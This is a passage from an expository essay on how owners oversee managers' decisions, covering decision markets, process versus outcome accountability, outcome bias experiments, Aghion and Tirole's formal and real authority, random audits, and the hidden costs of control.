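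Critics of futarchy consider this gap between conditional and causal estimates fundamental, and the 2025 essay *Futarchy's Fundamental Flaw* is about it. Hanson has acknowledged the problem since at least 2002 but considers it manageable. He built his version of the example as a worst case, and when he varied the relation between the two values, he found that the bias rarely reversed the advice.

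He argues that the two estimates differ only when the decision depends on information that the prices don't contain. The board could publish what it knows, let its members trade, or commit to following the prices. The time of the decision should also be clear, so that traders don't expect the board to learn more before it acts. He suggests measuring prices over a short period announced in advance, and paying more for information just before that period begins.

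These remedies help, but following the prices may not be enough if traders also face the incentive to protect an option's lead. Suppose B has a 60% chance of delivering on time. A is equally likely to be excellent, with a 90% chance, or poor, with a 20% chance, so its average is 55%. There is a 50% probability that someone will discover which it is before trading ends, and the price will then reveal it. If the news is bad, the owner will choose B and refund the trades in A. A trader who buys A today therefore ignores that possibility. If the owner also chooses A when there is no news, the contract is worth

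(0.25 × 0.90 + 0.50 × 0.55) / 0.75 = 0.67

Supplier A's price is higher than supplier B's, which is 0.60. If trading is about to end without any news, everyone knows that A's chance is only 55%. But a trader who lowered A's price to 0.55 would earn nothing, because the owner would then choose B. A's price therefore stays above 0.60, and the owner chooses A, the worse supplier.

Random choices deal with both problems. In one of Hanson's proposals, the decision maker rolls two dice. If both show a one, a coin toss decides, and the relevant contracts pay only in that case. The chief executive's plan then has no influence on whether he stays, so traders would price the contracts at 80 and 95, their true averages. Traders also can't affect which contract will pay, so they have no reason to protect an option's lead. The coin toss selects the worse option in one case out of 72. But nearly all trades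 end in a refund, so the stakes must be much larger to motivate traders to do the same research, as in Chen and colleagues' design.

Hanson also suggests a less harmful version for organisations that let market prices decide which proposed changes to adopt. They would randomly reject about 5% of the changes they would otherwise accept. He thinks occasionally skipping a good change does less harm than making a bad one. This should give reliable estimates of what happens without a change, but the estimates of what happens with one may still be biased. He doesn't expect theory to settle which design is best, and hopes to compare several in laboratory experiments.

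### Trying decision markets in practice

A large body of evidence from laboratories, elections and companies suggests that prediction markets' forecasts are often highly accurate. Wang and Pfeiffer mention only a handful of empirical studies of decision markets. The success of prediction markets is only indirect evidence for decision markets, because the owner of a prediction market doesn't cancel trades that change her mind.

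Hanson writes in *My Best Idea* that office politics made it hard to find organisations willing to try decision markets, but that trials have begun in the last few years. Blockchain organisations have been among the most willing. Optimism tried decision markets on grants in 2025, and MetaDAO uses them to decide on proposals.

In such a trial, the organisation has to compare the projects the traders favoured with projects that another method, such as a committee, chose from the same applicants and that were given the same funding. Good results from the traders' projects aren't enough, since a grant helps almost any project. As with the two groups of buyers, the organisation would need about 280 decisions under each method to tell a 70% success rate from a 60% one, and a few rounds of grants would usually provide fewer. It could learn sooner whether the forecasts were accurate by comparing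 prices with results for the projects it funded, but this would not show whether traders had kept a better project from being chosen.

The organisation must also choose what the contracts measure. If they pay based on how much money users deposit with a project within three months, traders will favour projects that attract deposits quickly, whatever happens afterwards. The contractor's punctuality bonus has the same problem, but here the measure affects which projects get funded as well as how hard people work on them.

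## Reviewing afterwards how a decision was made

A decision market pays traders according to the result and lets them keep their methods private. An owner who wants to know how her purchasing manager made a decision can instead read his files after the order is complete and ask him to explain his reasoning. Unlike approving a rule in advance, this review doesn't delay orders, and she can limit it to the orders she chooses.

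Psychologists distinguish *process accountability*, where a decision-maker answers for how they decided regardless of the result, from *outcome accountability*, where they answer for the result regardless of how they reached it. Someone reviewing the process has to settle what evidence to look at, what counts as good procedure, and what the decision-maker gains by meeting that standard. Usually the gain is protection from blame for a bad result.

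### What the protection is worth

The earlier example of the procedure record shows how much this protection can matter. Care still costs the manager 1 per order, raises his success rate from 60% to 70% and raises the chance of a good-looking file from 0.2 to 0.9. Suppose the owner can now dock his pay:

| When the owner docks his pay | How often a careful manager loses pay | How often a careless manager loses pay | Smallest penalty that induces care | Careful manager's expected loss per order |
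|---|---|---|---|---|
| After every failed order | 30% | 40% | 10 | 3.00 |
| After a failed order with a bad file | 3% | 32% | 3.45 | 0.10 |
| After finding a bad file in a random 30% of orders | 3% | 24% | 4.76 | 0.14 |

If she penalises every failure, a careful manager expects to lose 3 per order through bad luck alone, and she would have to raise his salary by about as much to keep him. If she excuses failures when the file is good, he expects to lose only 0.10. She then has to read only the files of failed orders, which make up three in ten orders if he is careful. Reading the same number of files chosen at random works slightly less well, because failures are more common after careless work.

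### The business judgment rule

Under the business judgment rule in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, courts presume that directors made a business decision on an informed basis, in good faith and in the honest belief that it served the company. A shareholder who sues over a decision that lost money has to overcome this presumption, for example by showing that the directors had a personal interest in the deal or were grossly negligent in informing themselves. If the shareholder fails, the judges do not consider whether the decision was wise, unless it was so extreme that no rational director could have made it.

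Without such a rule, directors would have good reason to avoid risks that shareholders want them to take. Suppose a venture has a 60% chance of earning a company $100 million and a 40% chance of losing it $80 million. On average, the company would gain $28 million, and a director who owns 0.1% of the shares would gain $28,000. But if a court would make him pay even 1% of any loss, he would pay $320,000 on average, so he would vote against the venture.

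The best-known case in which directors lost the protection is Smith v. Van Gorkom (1985). Jerome Van Gorkom, the chairman of Trans Union, had negotiated the company's sale at $55 a share, 48% above the last market price. The directors approved the sale at a two-hour meeting he had called at short notice. They relied mainly on his twenty-minute talk, had no written valuation and had not studied the merger agreement. The Delaware Supreme Court ruled three to two that they had been grossly negligent. The high price did not excuse them, because they had not found out what the company was worth. The parties later settled for $23.5 million.

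The Disney case had the opposite outcome. Disney hired Michael Ovitz as its president in 1995 and dismissed him after fourteen months, which entitled him to severance worth about $130 million. Shareholders sued, and in 2006 the Delaware Supreme Court upheld a judgment in the directors' favour. The committee that approved his contract had fallen short of best practice, which would have been to give each member a table showing what Ovitz would receive in every foreseeable circumstance. But the members knew enough about the terms that the court did not find them grossly negligent.

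Trans Union's directors were therefore liable even though their deal paid shareholders far more than the market price, while Disney's directors were not liable for an expensive failure. However, carelessness makes directors liable only if it amounts to gross negligence, so the rule gives them little reason to improve an adequate procedure. In 1986, Delaware also allowed companies to exempt directors from paying damages for carelessness, though not for disloyalty or bad faith, and many companies did so.

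### Early experiments

To test whether people decide better when they expect a review of their process, researchers typically give participants a series of judgements to make and tell them beforehand how they will be assessed. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, describe a literature that mostly favours process accountability. Simonson and Staw (1992) found that it made people less inclined to keep investing in a failing course of action just because they had already spent money on it. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996) found that it made people's probability judgements better calibrated, which means that events they called 70% likely happened closer to 70% of the time.

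Psychologists offer two explanations. People who expect a review of their process can relax a little, because they know that a defensible procedure will keep them out of trouble. Expecting a review also makes them think about how to decide. Holding people accountable for outcomes adds pressure without guidance, and Siegel-Jacobs and Yates compared it to shouting "get a hit" at a batter.

Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017) point out in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use* that process accountability did not make participants in Siegel-Jacobs and Yates's experiments more accurate overall. It improved their calibration in one experiment and their ability to tell likely from unlikely events in another. It also made them use irrelevant information more often.

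Patil and colleagues see two further problems with applying such results to organisations. Participants under process accountability usually did not know what their reviewer considered good procedure, so they had to find reasons that would satisfy almost anyone. Employees generally know the approved procedure and can follow it without thinking. The experimenters may also have treated the process group with more respect, since they often promised its members an interview about their reasoning but often offered the outcome group only the prospect of a bonus. Some of the benefit may have come from the ambiguous standard or the courteous treatment.

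### Simple and complex judgements

The advantage of process accountability also depends on the task, as de Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga found in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (2011). In three studies, participants made judgements from several clues. Process accountability produced better judgements than outcome accountability in elemental tasks, where each clue adds a fixed amount to the answer whatever the other clues are. It had no such advantage in configural tasks, where the effect of one clue depends on the others.

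De Langhe and colleagues explain this by how people solve the two kinds of task. In an elemental task, people can work out how much weight each clue deserves, and they do so more carefully when they have to explain themselves. In a configural task, they do better by recalling similar cases and judging by resemblance, and process accountability does not improve that.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested a related idea with imaginary bugs. Participants estimated how poisonous each bug was, on a scale from 0 to 50, from four visible features such as the length of its legs. Each feature had a value from 0 to 5. In the elemental task, the correct answer was

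y = 4x₁ + 3x₂ + 2x₃ + x₄

and in the configural task it was

y = (4x₁ + 3x₂ + 2x₃ + x₄ + 2x₁x₂x₃ + x₂x₃x₄) / 8.5

An extra point of x₁ always adds 4 in the elemental task. In the configural task it adds about 0.5 when x₂ and x₃ are both 0, and 6.4 when both are 5.

The researchers expected that having to explain their judgements would push people towards explicit rules, which should help in the elemental task and hurt in the configural one. Participants made 250 practice judgements with feedback, and one group had to explain 20 of them well enough for someone else to reproduce the answer. In the final test of the configural task, the typical error was 6.2 among the 49 people who had given explanations and 5.5 among the 48 in the ordinary control group. In the elemental task, with 55 people in each group, it was 6.2 with explanations and 5.8 without. The statistical analysis favoured no effect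 in either task. The elemental test results were about eleven times as likely if explaining did not help as if it did.

Giving an explanation made people slightly less confident in the judgement they had just made. But those who gave fuller explanations were no more accurate than the others. This should worry an owner who reads her manager's explanations, because it suggests that a good explanation may be poor evidence of a good judgement.

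These results do not directly contradict those of de Langhe and colleagues, who compared process accountability with outcome accountability. Hoffmann and colleagues compared process accountability with no request for explanations, and paid everyone for accuracy. They suggest that outcome accountability may have made people perform worse in the earlier experiments, so that process accountability looked helpful by comparison. Alternatively, twenty short explanations to a stranger may be too weak a form of accountability to change how anyone thinks.

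### A ten-month forecasting tournament

Most accountability experiments last a single session, so participants have little time to learn from results. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) ran one for ten months in a forecasting tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. The 1,850 participants, most of them American and nearly all graduates, could forecast up to 137 political and economic events, such as whether the World Health Organization would report a case of Ebola in the European Union before June 2015. They gave probabilities, wrote justifications and could revise their forecasts until the answer was known.

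Everyone took the same 90-minute course in forecasting. Its guidelines included finding out how often similar events had happened, allowing for the passage of time, and reviewing past mistakes. The researchers then randomly assigned participants to one of three regimes. About a third worked alone and the rest in teams, but teamwork did not significantly change how the regimes compared.

Under outcome accountability, forecasters could use the guidelines or ignore them. Their goal was accuracy, and they received an accuracy score whenever a question closed, about three times a month.

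Under process accountability, they received a monthly score from 0 to 100 for how they worked. Half of the score came from counts of what they did:

- how often they updated each forecast
- how many links they put in their justifications
- how many news stories they opened on the site
- how many substantial comments they wrote

Forecasters in teams were scored on a few more measures. Chang and colleagues chose the measures because people who did more of these things had been more accurate in three earlier years of the tournament. Forecasters knew roughly how the researchers calculated this half of the score but not which activities counted.

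The other half came from trained forecasters outside the experiment. They rated each justification from 1 to 5 on how much it helped them with their own forecasts and how insightfully it applied the guidelines. About eleven people rated each one, without seeing the writer's name or probability. The researchers corrected for raters who were unusually harsh or lenient.

Under the hybrid regime, accuracy and process counted equally. The table gives the main results:

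| Regime | Brier score of the group's averaged forecasts | Equivalent steady probability for the right answer | How often a reader of a comment changed a forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | 0.330 | 59% | 10.6% |
| Hybrid | 0.297 | 61% | 9.9% |
| Outcome | 0.277 | 63% | 8.2% |

This version of the Brier score runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for a completely wrong one. The third column shows the probability a forecaster would have to assign to the right answer every time, on questions with two possible answers, to earn the same score.

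Outcome accountability therefore produced the most accurate forecasts, by a modest margin. The scores in the table are for the average of everyone's forecasts under each regime, and the regimes differed less when individuals were scored separately. Individuals under process accountability did slightly worse than those under outcome accountability on the Brier score, but a second measure of accuracy showed no significant overall difference. Individuals under the hybrid regime did about as well as those under outcome accountability. The process and outcome groups were equally accurate at the start of the season, and the gap appeared on later questions, as we would expect if people gradually learned from their accuracy scores which methods worked.

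Process accountability helped people share what they knew. Readers were more likely to revise their forecasts after reading a comment from someone under process accountability, and 85% of all such revisions were improvements. The average improvement per revision was the same under every regime, so these comments helped more because they persuaded readers more often. The hybrid regime kept most of this benefit and lost little accuracy.

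Rewarding the process did not improve accuracy, which is puzzling because forecasters who reported using the guidelines were more accurate under all three regimes. Chang and colleagues suggest that people who expect a review of their thinking become self-conscious and stay close to standard practice. Alternatively, the measures may have become less informative about how well people were thinking once they affected the score. A curious forecaster opens many news stories and thinks hard about them, but rewarding people for opening stories does not make them curious. The experiment does not show which explanation is right.

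Chang and colleagues could test only one version of each regime, and they do not claim to have covered every reasonable form of process accountability. Better guidelines or more detailed feedback might have closed the gap. Forecasters under process accountability saw how each question turned out but did not get their accuracy scores until the season ended. The tournament also suited outcome accountability unusually well because it had more than 130 questions with clear answers in less than a year.

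A separate group that was not held accountable for anything scored 0.411. Its members had not taken the forecasting course, and Chang and colleagues had recruited them differently, so the group is weak evidence of how much accountability of any kind helps.

### Combining the experiments

*The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance* (Sharon, Drach-Zahavy and Srulovici, 2022) combined nine experiments from seven articles, including those by Chang and de Langhe and their colleagues. Overall, performance was 0.09 standard deviations higher under outcome accountability than under process accountability, a difference that is not statistically significant. Performance was 0.48 standard deviations higher under outcome accountability in the six experiments with complex tasks, but 0.96 higher under process accountability in the three with simple tasks.

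This pattern fits the tournament and the advantage that de Langhe and colleagues found in elemental tasks, but the estimates are fragile. Sharon and colleagues report that 96% of the variation among the nine results reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance. The figure was still 92% among the complex tasks and 84% among the simple ones, so complexity does not explain most of the disagreement. The classification is also debatable, because it treats thinking of ideas for a new product as a simple task with a complexity rating of zero.

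Their table of group sizes also appears to contain errors. For one experiment, it lists 80 people under outcome accountability and none under process accountability. It swaps the sizes of two of Chang and colleagues' groups, then repeats the same two numbers for an unrelated experiment. The rows add up to 1,362 participants, but the text gives 1,080. If the calculations also used the repeated numbers, the unrelated experiment may have had far too much weight. Until someone checks the calculations, the two large effects are best read as rough indications.

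### When the reviewer knows how it turned out

Reviewers can rely too heavily on results when they judge a decision. This habit, called outcome bias, persists even when people know everything about how someone made the decision.

In an experiment at Tilburg University, 67 pairs of participants played five rounds as principal and agent. In each round, the agent divided 100 points of the principal's money between a safe asset and a risky one. The risky asset gained 250% with probability 1/3 and otherwise lost everything. The principal then chose how much of a separate sum to give the agent as a reward. All the principals saw how much the agent had put at risk and knew that chance decided the rest. About half of them also saw the result before they chose the reward. The average rewards, in points, were:

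| When the principal chose the reward | After good luck | After bad luck |
|---|---|---|
| Before the result | 18.7 | 18.9 |
| After the result | 28.8 | 10.5 |

The bias also appeared among 297 people online who rated an imaginary adviser's decision and had no money at stake. They rated the decision separately from its result and still rated it higher after a success. The generosity a principal may feel after winning money is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

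In a further experiment at Heidelberg, principals told their agents beforehand which investment strategy they wanted. They were still more satisfied with an agent who departed from the request and was lucky than with one who followed it and was unlucky.

This is a serious problem for an owner who reviews only failed orders, because she knows before opening any file that the order failed. Suppose this knowledge raises the chance that she rejects a careful manager's file from 10% to 40%, and a careless manager's file from 80% to 90%. She then has to raise the penalty from 3.45 to 4.17 to induce care, and a careful manager's expected loss rises from 0.10 to 0.50 per order, so the review gives him much less of the protection it was supposed to provide.

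### Remedies for outcome bias

*Understanding Outcome Bias* (Brownback and Kuhn, 2019) tested some ways to remove the bias. In the experiment, a principal won $6 if a die landed on one of her winning numbers. She started with one number, and the agent could buy her up to four more at 50 cents each. She always saw how many he had bought. She could then reduce his earnings by up to $4, paying 25 cents for each dollar she took away.

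Principals who also saw the die took away about $1.50 on average after a loss and $0.50 after a win. Bad luck increased the punishment as much as a drop in effort of 1.4 standard deviations would have. When the researchers hid the die until the principals had decided, punishment responded twice as strongly to the agent's effort.

Hiding the result therefore works, but when principals could choose whether to look at the die first, nearly 90% looked if it was free, and 30% were willing to pay. They already knew exactly what the agent had done, so they could learn nothing more about his effort from the die.

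Brownback and Kuhn also asked outsiders, who had nothing to gain from the die, to set the punishment at their own expense. Bad luck influenced them just as much, so disappointment or envy is unlikely to explain the whole effect. In a separate test, people saw an agent's effort and luck in one round and guessed his average effort over all 13 rounds. They guessed lower for unlucky agents, as if bad luck revealed something about an agent's character.

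For the purchasing manager, this suggests that someone other than the reviewer should remove the delivery records before the review and restore them only after the reviewer has written down her verdict. The sample must also include successful orders, or the reviewer could infer that every order in it had failed. In the earlier example, a careful manager loses 0.14 per order under an unbiased review of a random 30% of orders, compared with 0.50 when a biased reviewer reads only the failures.

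### How agents respond to biased reviewers

Agents seem to understand outcome bias better than principals do. When Brownback and Kuhn let agents decide whether the principal would see the die before punishing them, they were nearly twice as likely to reveal good luck as bad luck. Of these agents, 64% were willing to pay to reveal it, and revealing it did reduce their punishments. A manager can do something similar by promptly reporting the orders that went well and asking that the others wait until next year's review.

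Punishing agents who were diligent but unlucky can also make them less diligent. Each dollar of punishment led agents who had already bought all four numbers to buy 0.19 fewer in the next round, on average, but led agents who had bought fewer than four to buy 0.12 more.

The bias can also change how much risk agents want to take. In the Tilburg experiment, when the risky asset paid off, the reward rose by about 0.46 points for each extra point the agent had invested in it. When the asset failed, the amount invested made no significant difference to the reward. Each extra point invested therefore raised the expected reward by about 0.15 points, so an agent who cared only about the average reward had reason to invest more, whatever the principal thought of the risk. Principals in that experiment could only give rewards. Where reviewers mainly punish failures, as they do when a complaint or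 a lawsuit starts the review, agents have reason to take less risk.

### Box-ticking and defensive conformity

Even without outcome bias, a reviewer still has to judge how much the documented procedure affected the decision. Patil and colleagues use the term "cosmetic compliance" for the worry that people will only pretend to follow a good process. A personnel department might complete every equal-opportunity form while the company keeps promoting the same kind of people. In company law, Smith v. Van Gorkom encouraged boards to commission fairness opinions, in which an investment bank states that the price of a deal is fair. Such an opinion can inform directors, but they can also show it to a court even if it made no difference to their vote.

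How serious people think this danger is depends partly on whom they trust. Patil and colleagues describe a study of American managers in which liberals tended to prefer outcome accountability for companies' personnel managers, and conservatives preferred it for state-school teachers. When participants learned that a group under outcome accountability had manipulated the figures, they blamed the system if they trusted the group and blamed the group if they did not. Their preferences are therefore poor evidence of which kind of accountability works better.

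A manager can also follow the standard procedure sincerely but for the wrong reason, to protect himself from blame. If the usual choice fails, he can say that he followed the procedure, while an unusual choice that fails looks like his own mistake. In Prat's model, agents who are watched conform for a different reason, because it makes them look able.

The protection can make him very reluctant to depart from the usual choice. Suppose the owner reviews failed orders and rejects the file 10% of the time if he used the usual supplier, but 60% of the time if he used a newcomer. The usual supplier succeeds 70% of the time, so he loses pay on 0.30 × 0.10, or 3%, of the orders he gives it. If he cares only about avoiding penalties, he will use the newcomer only when

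(1 − q) × 0.60 < 0.03

where q is the newcomer's chance of success. He therefore stays with the usual supplier unless the newcomer is more than 95% certain to succeed, although the owner would want him to switch at anything above 70%.

Wanting a good justification can also distort the choice. Patil and colleagues mention evidence that process accountability can make people more susceptible to the decoy effect, in which an inferior option makes a similar but better one more attractive. Suppose a manager can't decide between supplier A, which is cheaper, and supplier B, which is faster. If he also gets a quote from a third supplier that is slower and more expensive than A but cheaper than B, he can write that A beat another bid on both price and speed. This makes A easier to defend, even though the third quote is no evidence that A is better than B.

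Hiding the result from the reviewer doesn't prevent defensive conformity. An owner who distrusts newcomers will reject the file whether or not she knows that the parts arrived on time.

### Reviews that leave room for judgement

The owner can reduce the pressure to conform by accepting good reasons for an unusual choice. In the example, if she rejected only 12% of the files on newcomers' failed orders, the manager would switch to a newcomer once its chance of success exceeded 75%. If she rejected files equally often for both suppliers, he would switch at 70%, as she wants. She should compare the reasons he wrote down with what he knew, and not count the unusual choice itself against him.

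She can also keep her preferences to herself. Patil and colleagues report that people who do not know what their reviewer thinks consider the evidence more thoroughly and even-handedly, while those who know tend to move towards the reviewer's view. The manager still needs to know what inquiries she expects, but not which supplier she would have chosen.

The tournament tried to discourage box-ticking by having people rate comments they could use themselves. A comment that merely repeated the guidelines would not have helped the raters forecast better, so it should have scored low for usefulness. In a purchasing department, buyers who order from the same suppliers could rate one another's notes. Like the tournament's raters, they would need to be far enough from competing for the same bonus to rate honestly.

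Keeping the exact measures secret makes them harder to manipulate, but it also leaves people less sure what to improve. Chang and colleagues suggest that more specific feedback on each guideline might have helped. Such feedback helps a manager learn, but it also makes it easier to appear to follow a good procedure without doing so.

A hybrid regime, which rewards both procedure and results, gives the manager a reason to care whether the procedure works. Patil and colleagues give the example of financial firms that limit the risks their investment staff may take and reward the returns they earn within those limits. They warn that people with two goals often concentrate on one and neglect the other. Forecasters under the hybrid regime in the tournament did not seem to do this much, but Chang and colleagues tried only an equal weighting of process and accuracy. They think the right weights will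 depend on the people, the task and how reliably good procedure leads to good results.

The tone of a review may also matter. Patil and colleagues contrast asking people to "justify/defend your views" with asking them to "help us to understand" those views. They expect people who feel trusted and competent to be more willing to abandon a deficient practice under process accountability, and to pay attention to their methods under outcome accountability. They base this hypothesis on research into motivation and close monitoring, and leave it for others to test.

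Finally, the owner can use the files to revise the procedure. If the manager records his reasons each time he chooses a newcomer, she can compare the results of those orders with the results of the usual ones. But she would need about 990 orders of each kind to distinguish a success rate of 75% from one of 70%, at the same error rate and power as before. She will have to decide whether to change the guideline long before then, using the recorded reasons.

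## Checking each decision or leaving discretion

If the owner approves each order before the manager sends it, she can stop a bad one before it costs her anything, whereas a review of last year's files comes too late to prevent last year's bad orders. She also doesn't have to define a good procedure in advance. But approving every order takes her time, delays the orders and may make the manager less careful.

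Suppose the manager gets a share m of orders wrong when nobody checks, and each wrong order costs L. A check costs c, including the delay, and catches a share d of the wrong orders. A manager who knows that the owner will check gets a share m′ wrong. Checking pays if

(m − m′(1 − d)) · L > c

If he is wrong 5% of the time either way, a check costs 3, and she catches 80% of his mistakes, checking saves money on average when a wrong order costs more than 75. That rules out checking most orders for bolts but not an order for a machine.

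Checking helps less if he relies on the owner to find his mistakes and makes more of them as a result. If his error rate starts at 5% and she catches 80% of his mistakes, fewer would get through than without checking until his rate reached 25%, not counting her time. If she catches only 30%, the whole benefit would be gone once his rate reached about 7%.

### Why a manager who expects to be overruled investigates less

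*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A manager with formal authority can overrule her subordinate, but if she knows too little to judge his proposals, she approves them and he has the real authority.

In Dessein's model of advice, the agent already has the information and the principal's final word makes him reveal less of it. In Aghion and Tirole's model, nobody has the information at first, and her final word makes the agent collect less. The steps are as follows:

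1. The owner and the manager each decide how hard to investigate several possible projects. At first the projects look alike, and some would be disastrous. Each person learns either everything about them or nothing.
2. If the manager has learned which project he likes best, he proposes it.
3. If the owner is informed, she picks her own favourite. If she isn't, she approves his proposal, because choosing blindly would be worse.
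4. If neither of them is informed, they do nothing.

Suppose the owner's favourite project is worth 100 to her and the manager's favourite is worth 1 to him. With probability α they are the same project. Otherwise, each one's favourite is worth nothing to the other. If the owner becomes informed with probability E and the manager with probability e, their expected gains before the cost of investigating are

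Owner: 100 · [E + (1 − E) · e · α]

Manager: E · α + (1 − E) · e

The manager's effort, e, appears only in the term multiplied by 1 − E because his work affects the decision only when the owner has learned nothing. The more she investigates, the less he gains from investigating. If becoming informed with probability e reduces his payoff by 0.625e², he chooses e = 0.8(1 − E). He would become informed 80% of the time if she never investigated, but only 40% of the time if she were informed half the time.

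The owner, in turn, investigates less when he is well informed and usually wants what she wants. If her investigation costs 100E², their choices settle at the levels in the table, which also shows what happens if that cost doubles or if she gives him the right to decide. In the last case, she can still suggest a project when he has found nothing.

| Chance that both prefer the same project | Arrangement | Owner informed | Manager informed | Owner's gain after her costs |
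|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Owner has the final word | 34% | 53% | 43.3 |
| 60% | The same, but investigating costs her twice as much | 15% | 68% | 45.3 |
| 60% | Manager has the right to decide | 13% | 74% | 45.9 |
| 30% | Owner has the final word | 43% | 45% | 32.3 |
| 30% | The same, but investigating costs her twice as much | 20% | 64% | 27.3 |
| 30% | Manager has the right to decide | 11% | 77% | 24.5 |

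When the owner and manager agree 60% of the time, the owner is better off if investigating costs her more. She has to accept more projects she wouldn't have chosen, but the manager finds projects more often, which more than makes up for it. When they agree only 30% of the time, the manager's extra work mostly produces projects that are worthless to her, so she should keep the final say and have time to use it.

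### How a principal can commit herself to interfere less

In the 60% case, the owner would gain 48 if she could promise never to investigate. The manager would not believe her, because once he had done his work she would want to check it. Aghion and Tirole remark that a promise to play golf instead wouldn't be credible either. A principal with too many subordinates can credibly commit to checking less, because she can't look closely at each one's work. They show that a principal who chooses the number of subordinates should keep adding them past the point where one more would be worth his cost if everyone's behaviour stayed the same.

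A principal who deals with many agents can also build a reputation for intervening only in important matters. If there were only one agent and one decision, she would overrule him whenever she was informed.

She can also let the agent start a project without approval and stop it later, at some expense. Suppose stopping it costs 30. She leaves the project alone if switching to her favourite would gain her 20, but stops it if switching would gain her 100. The agent keeps most of his reason to investigate, and she avoids her largest losses.

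Pay is another way to reduce interference. A manager who receives part of the profit has more reason to investigate, and his employer has less reason to check his proposals. Aghion and Tirole cite an account of General Electric in the 1980s, where headquarters gave its long-established businesses little attention and ran them through budgets and bonuses. Headquarters was closely involved in aircraft engines and medical equipment, for which good bonuses were harder to design.

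A principal has the strongest reason to keep authority when she already knows the subject. If her experience alone leads her to the right choice at least as often as the agent's preferred option would suit her, she gains nothing from his initiative. Aghion and Tirole therefore expect firms to keep control over the activities they know best. They also expect firms to centralise decisions that affect other divisions, such as advertising or bargaining with unions, and to delegate manufacturing and purchasing.

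An owner can't measure lost initiative by counting the proposals she rejects. A manager who knows she will turn down his favourite project may never propose it, so a low rejection rate can mean either that they agree or that he has stopped proposing projects she would reject.

### Random checks

In Aghion and Tirole's model, checking discourages good work because nobody knows in advance which project is right. But when both sides know beforehand what would be wrong, such as taking a bribe or inventing a quote, more checks improve behaviour, and the owner doesn't need to check everything.

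Suppose the manager gains g from misconduct on an order, the owner checks a share q of orders at random, and a check that finds misconduct costs him F. He stays honest if

q · F > g

With a gain of 1 and a penalty of 20, she has to check slightly more than 5% of orders, or about 50 if there are 1,000 in a year. She can choose which ones to check after the work is finished.

This works only if the penalty is large. If her harshest penalty is to withhold a bonus of 2, she has to check half of all orders. If she can withhold only 0.5, he still profits from misconduct even when she checks every order, unless she checks early enough to cancel the order and his gain with it.

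She also has to recognise misconduct when she sees it. Suppose a check condemns a dishonest order with probability d and an honest one with probability f. The condition becomes

q · (d − f) · F > g

If d is 60% and f is 10%, the owner must check 10% of orders instead of 5% for the penalty of 20 to deter bad choices. An honest manager then loses an average of 0.2 per order through false accusations. If the owner can't tell a good choice from a bad one, d equals f and no amount of checking deters bad choices.

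Random checks also do little about honest mistakes. Checking 5% of decisions can deter nearly all deliberate misconduct but finds only one careless error in twenty. And if the checks deter misconduct, they find none, which tempts the owner to stop checking. She can resist the temptation by having someone else draw the sample and carry out the checks.

She can save effort by checking only what the manager has a reason to lie about. Suppose a fifth of orders need the expensive supplier, which he prefers, and using it unnecessarily gains him 1. If the penalty for lying is 4, a one-in-four chance of being checked is enough to deter him. He has no reason to claim falsely that the cheap supplier will do, so she only has to check a quarter of his requests for the expensive one, which is 5% of all orders rather than 25%.

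### When to ask for more evidence

Sometimes the manager can gather evidence whenever he likes and show the owner only what helps him, though he can't falsify it. *When to Request Evidence?* (Espitia and Muñoz-Rodríguez, 2026) studies how often the owner should ask him for updates when she can't pay him.

Suppose a supplier's contract is up for renewal at the end of the year. The supplier has an 80% chance of being in good shape in the first half of the year, and an 80% chance of staying in the same condition, good or bad, in the second half. The owner wants to renew only if the supplier is in good shape at the end of the year, while the manager always wants to renew. A right decision is worth 1 to the owner, and a renewal is worth 1 to the manager. An inspection costs each of them 0.12. In each half of the year, the manager has a 50% chance of learning the supplier's condition without an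 inspection.

If the manager shared the owner's aims, she should ask for an inspection at the end of the year only if he had reported nothing earlier. But the actual manager has different aims, and he can exploit this plan by inspecting early without being asked, reporting good news and hiding bad news. After a good report, she asks for nothing more, and he keeps quiet if the supplier later deteriorates.

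She can prevent this by asking for an inspection at the end unless his earlier report was unfavourable:

| Owner's plan | Right decisions | Her expected inspection costs | Her net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect at the end only if he has reported nothing, and he reports everything | 95% | 0.060 | 0.890 |
| The same plan, but he exploits it | 82% | 0.120 | 0.700 |
| Inspect at the end unless he reported bad news | 99% | 0.108 | 0.882 |

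Espitia and Muñoz-Rodríguez prove that for intermediate inspection costs like these, the principal should be more willing to ask for evidence when earlier reports favour what the agent wants than when they go against his interest. When inspection costs are low for both sides, the simple plan can work without this change.

Espitia and Muñoz-Rodríguez had liver transplants in mind. American transplant centres report laboratory results that determine each patient's priority, and sicker patients rank higher. The centres must renew the results every seven days for the sickest patients, and every month, three months or year for the others. They may also update them voluntarily. According to a study they cite, centres promptly report changes that raise a patient's priority but wait until the deadline to report changes that lower it. The schedule already requires the most frequent evidence for the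 patients with the highest priority, though there is also a medical reason to test very sick people often.

### Laboratory evidence on control

These models assume that an agent responds only to what he can gain or lose, but he may also resent control. Kosfeld and Falk (2006), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, tested this in an experiment where a principal could impose a minimum level of performance before the agent chose how much to do for her. A purely selfish agent would do as little as he could, so a minimum could only help her. But most agents did less when the principal imposed a minimum than when she didn't, and most of those who did less said they saw the minimum as a sign of distrust. In an early draft of the paper, Falk and Kosfeld's *Distrust* (2004), most principals chose not to impose a minimum, and they received more on average than those who did.

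Stricter control did not always leave the principal worse off. Suppose a manager would voluntarily spend 30 hours on a project. A minimum of 10 hours might offend him so much that he spends only 15. A minimum of 40 hours might offend him just as much, but the owner still gets 40 hours if she can enforce it. A weak control can therefore be worse for the owner than either a strict one or none.

The effect is less robust than the original experiment suggested. *Hidden Costs of Control* (Ploner, Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer, 2010) repeated the versions with low and medium minimums three times, with 364 participants in total. The results largely conflicted with the original ones. Hidden costs were mostly small, and there was little trust between principals and agents. Kessler and Leider (2012) found that a minimum often did not reduce effort when both parties had agreed to it. An owner may therefore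 avoid much of the resentment by agreeing with her manager beforehand on which orders she will check.

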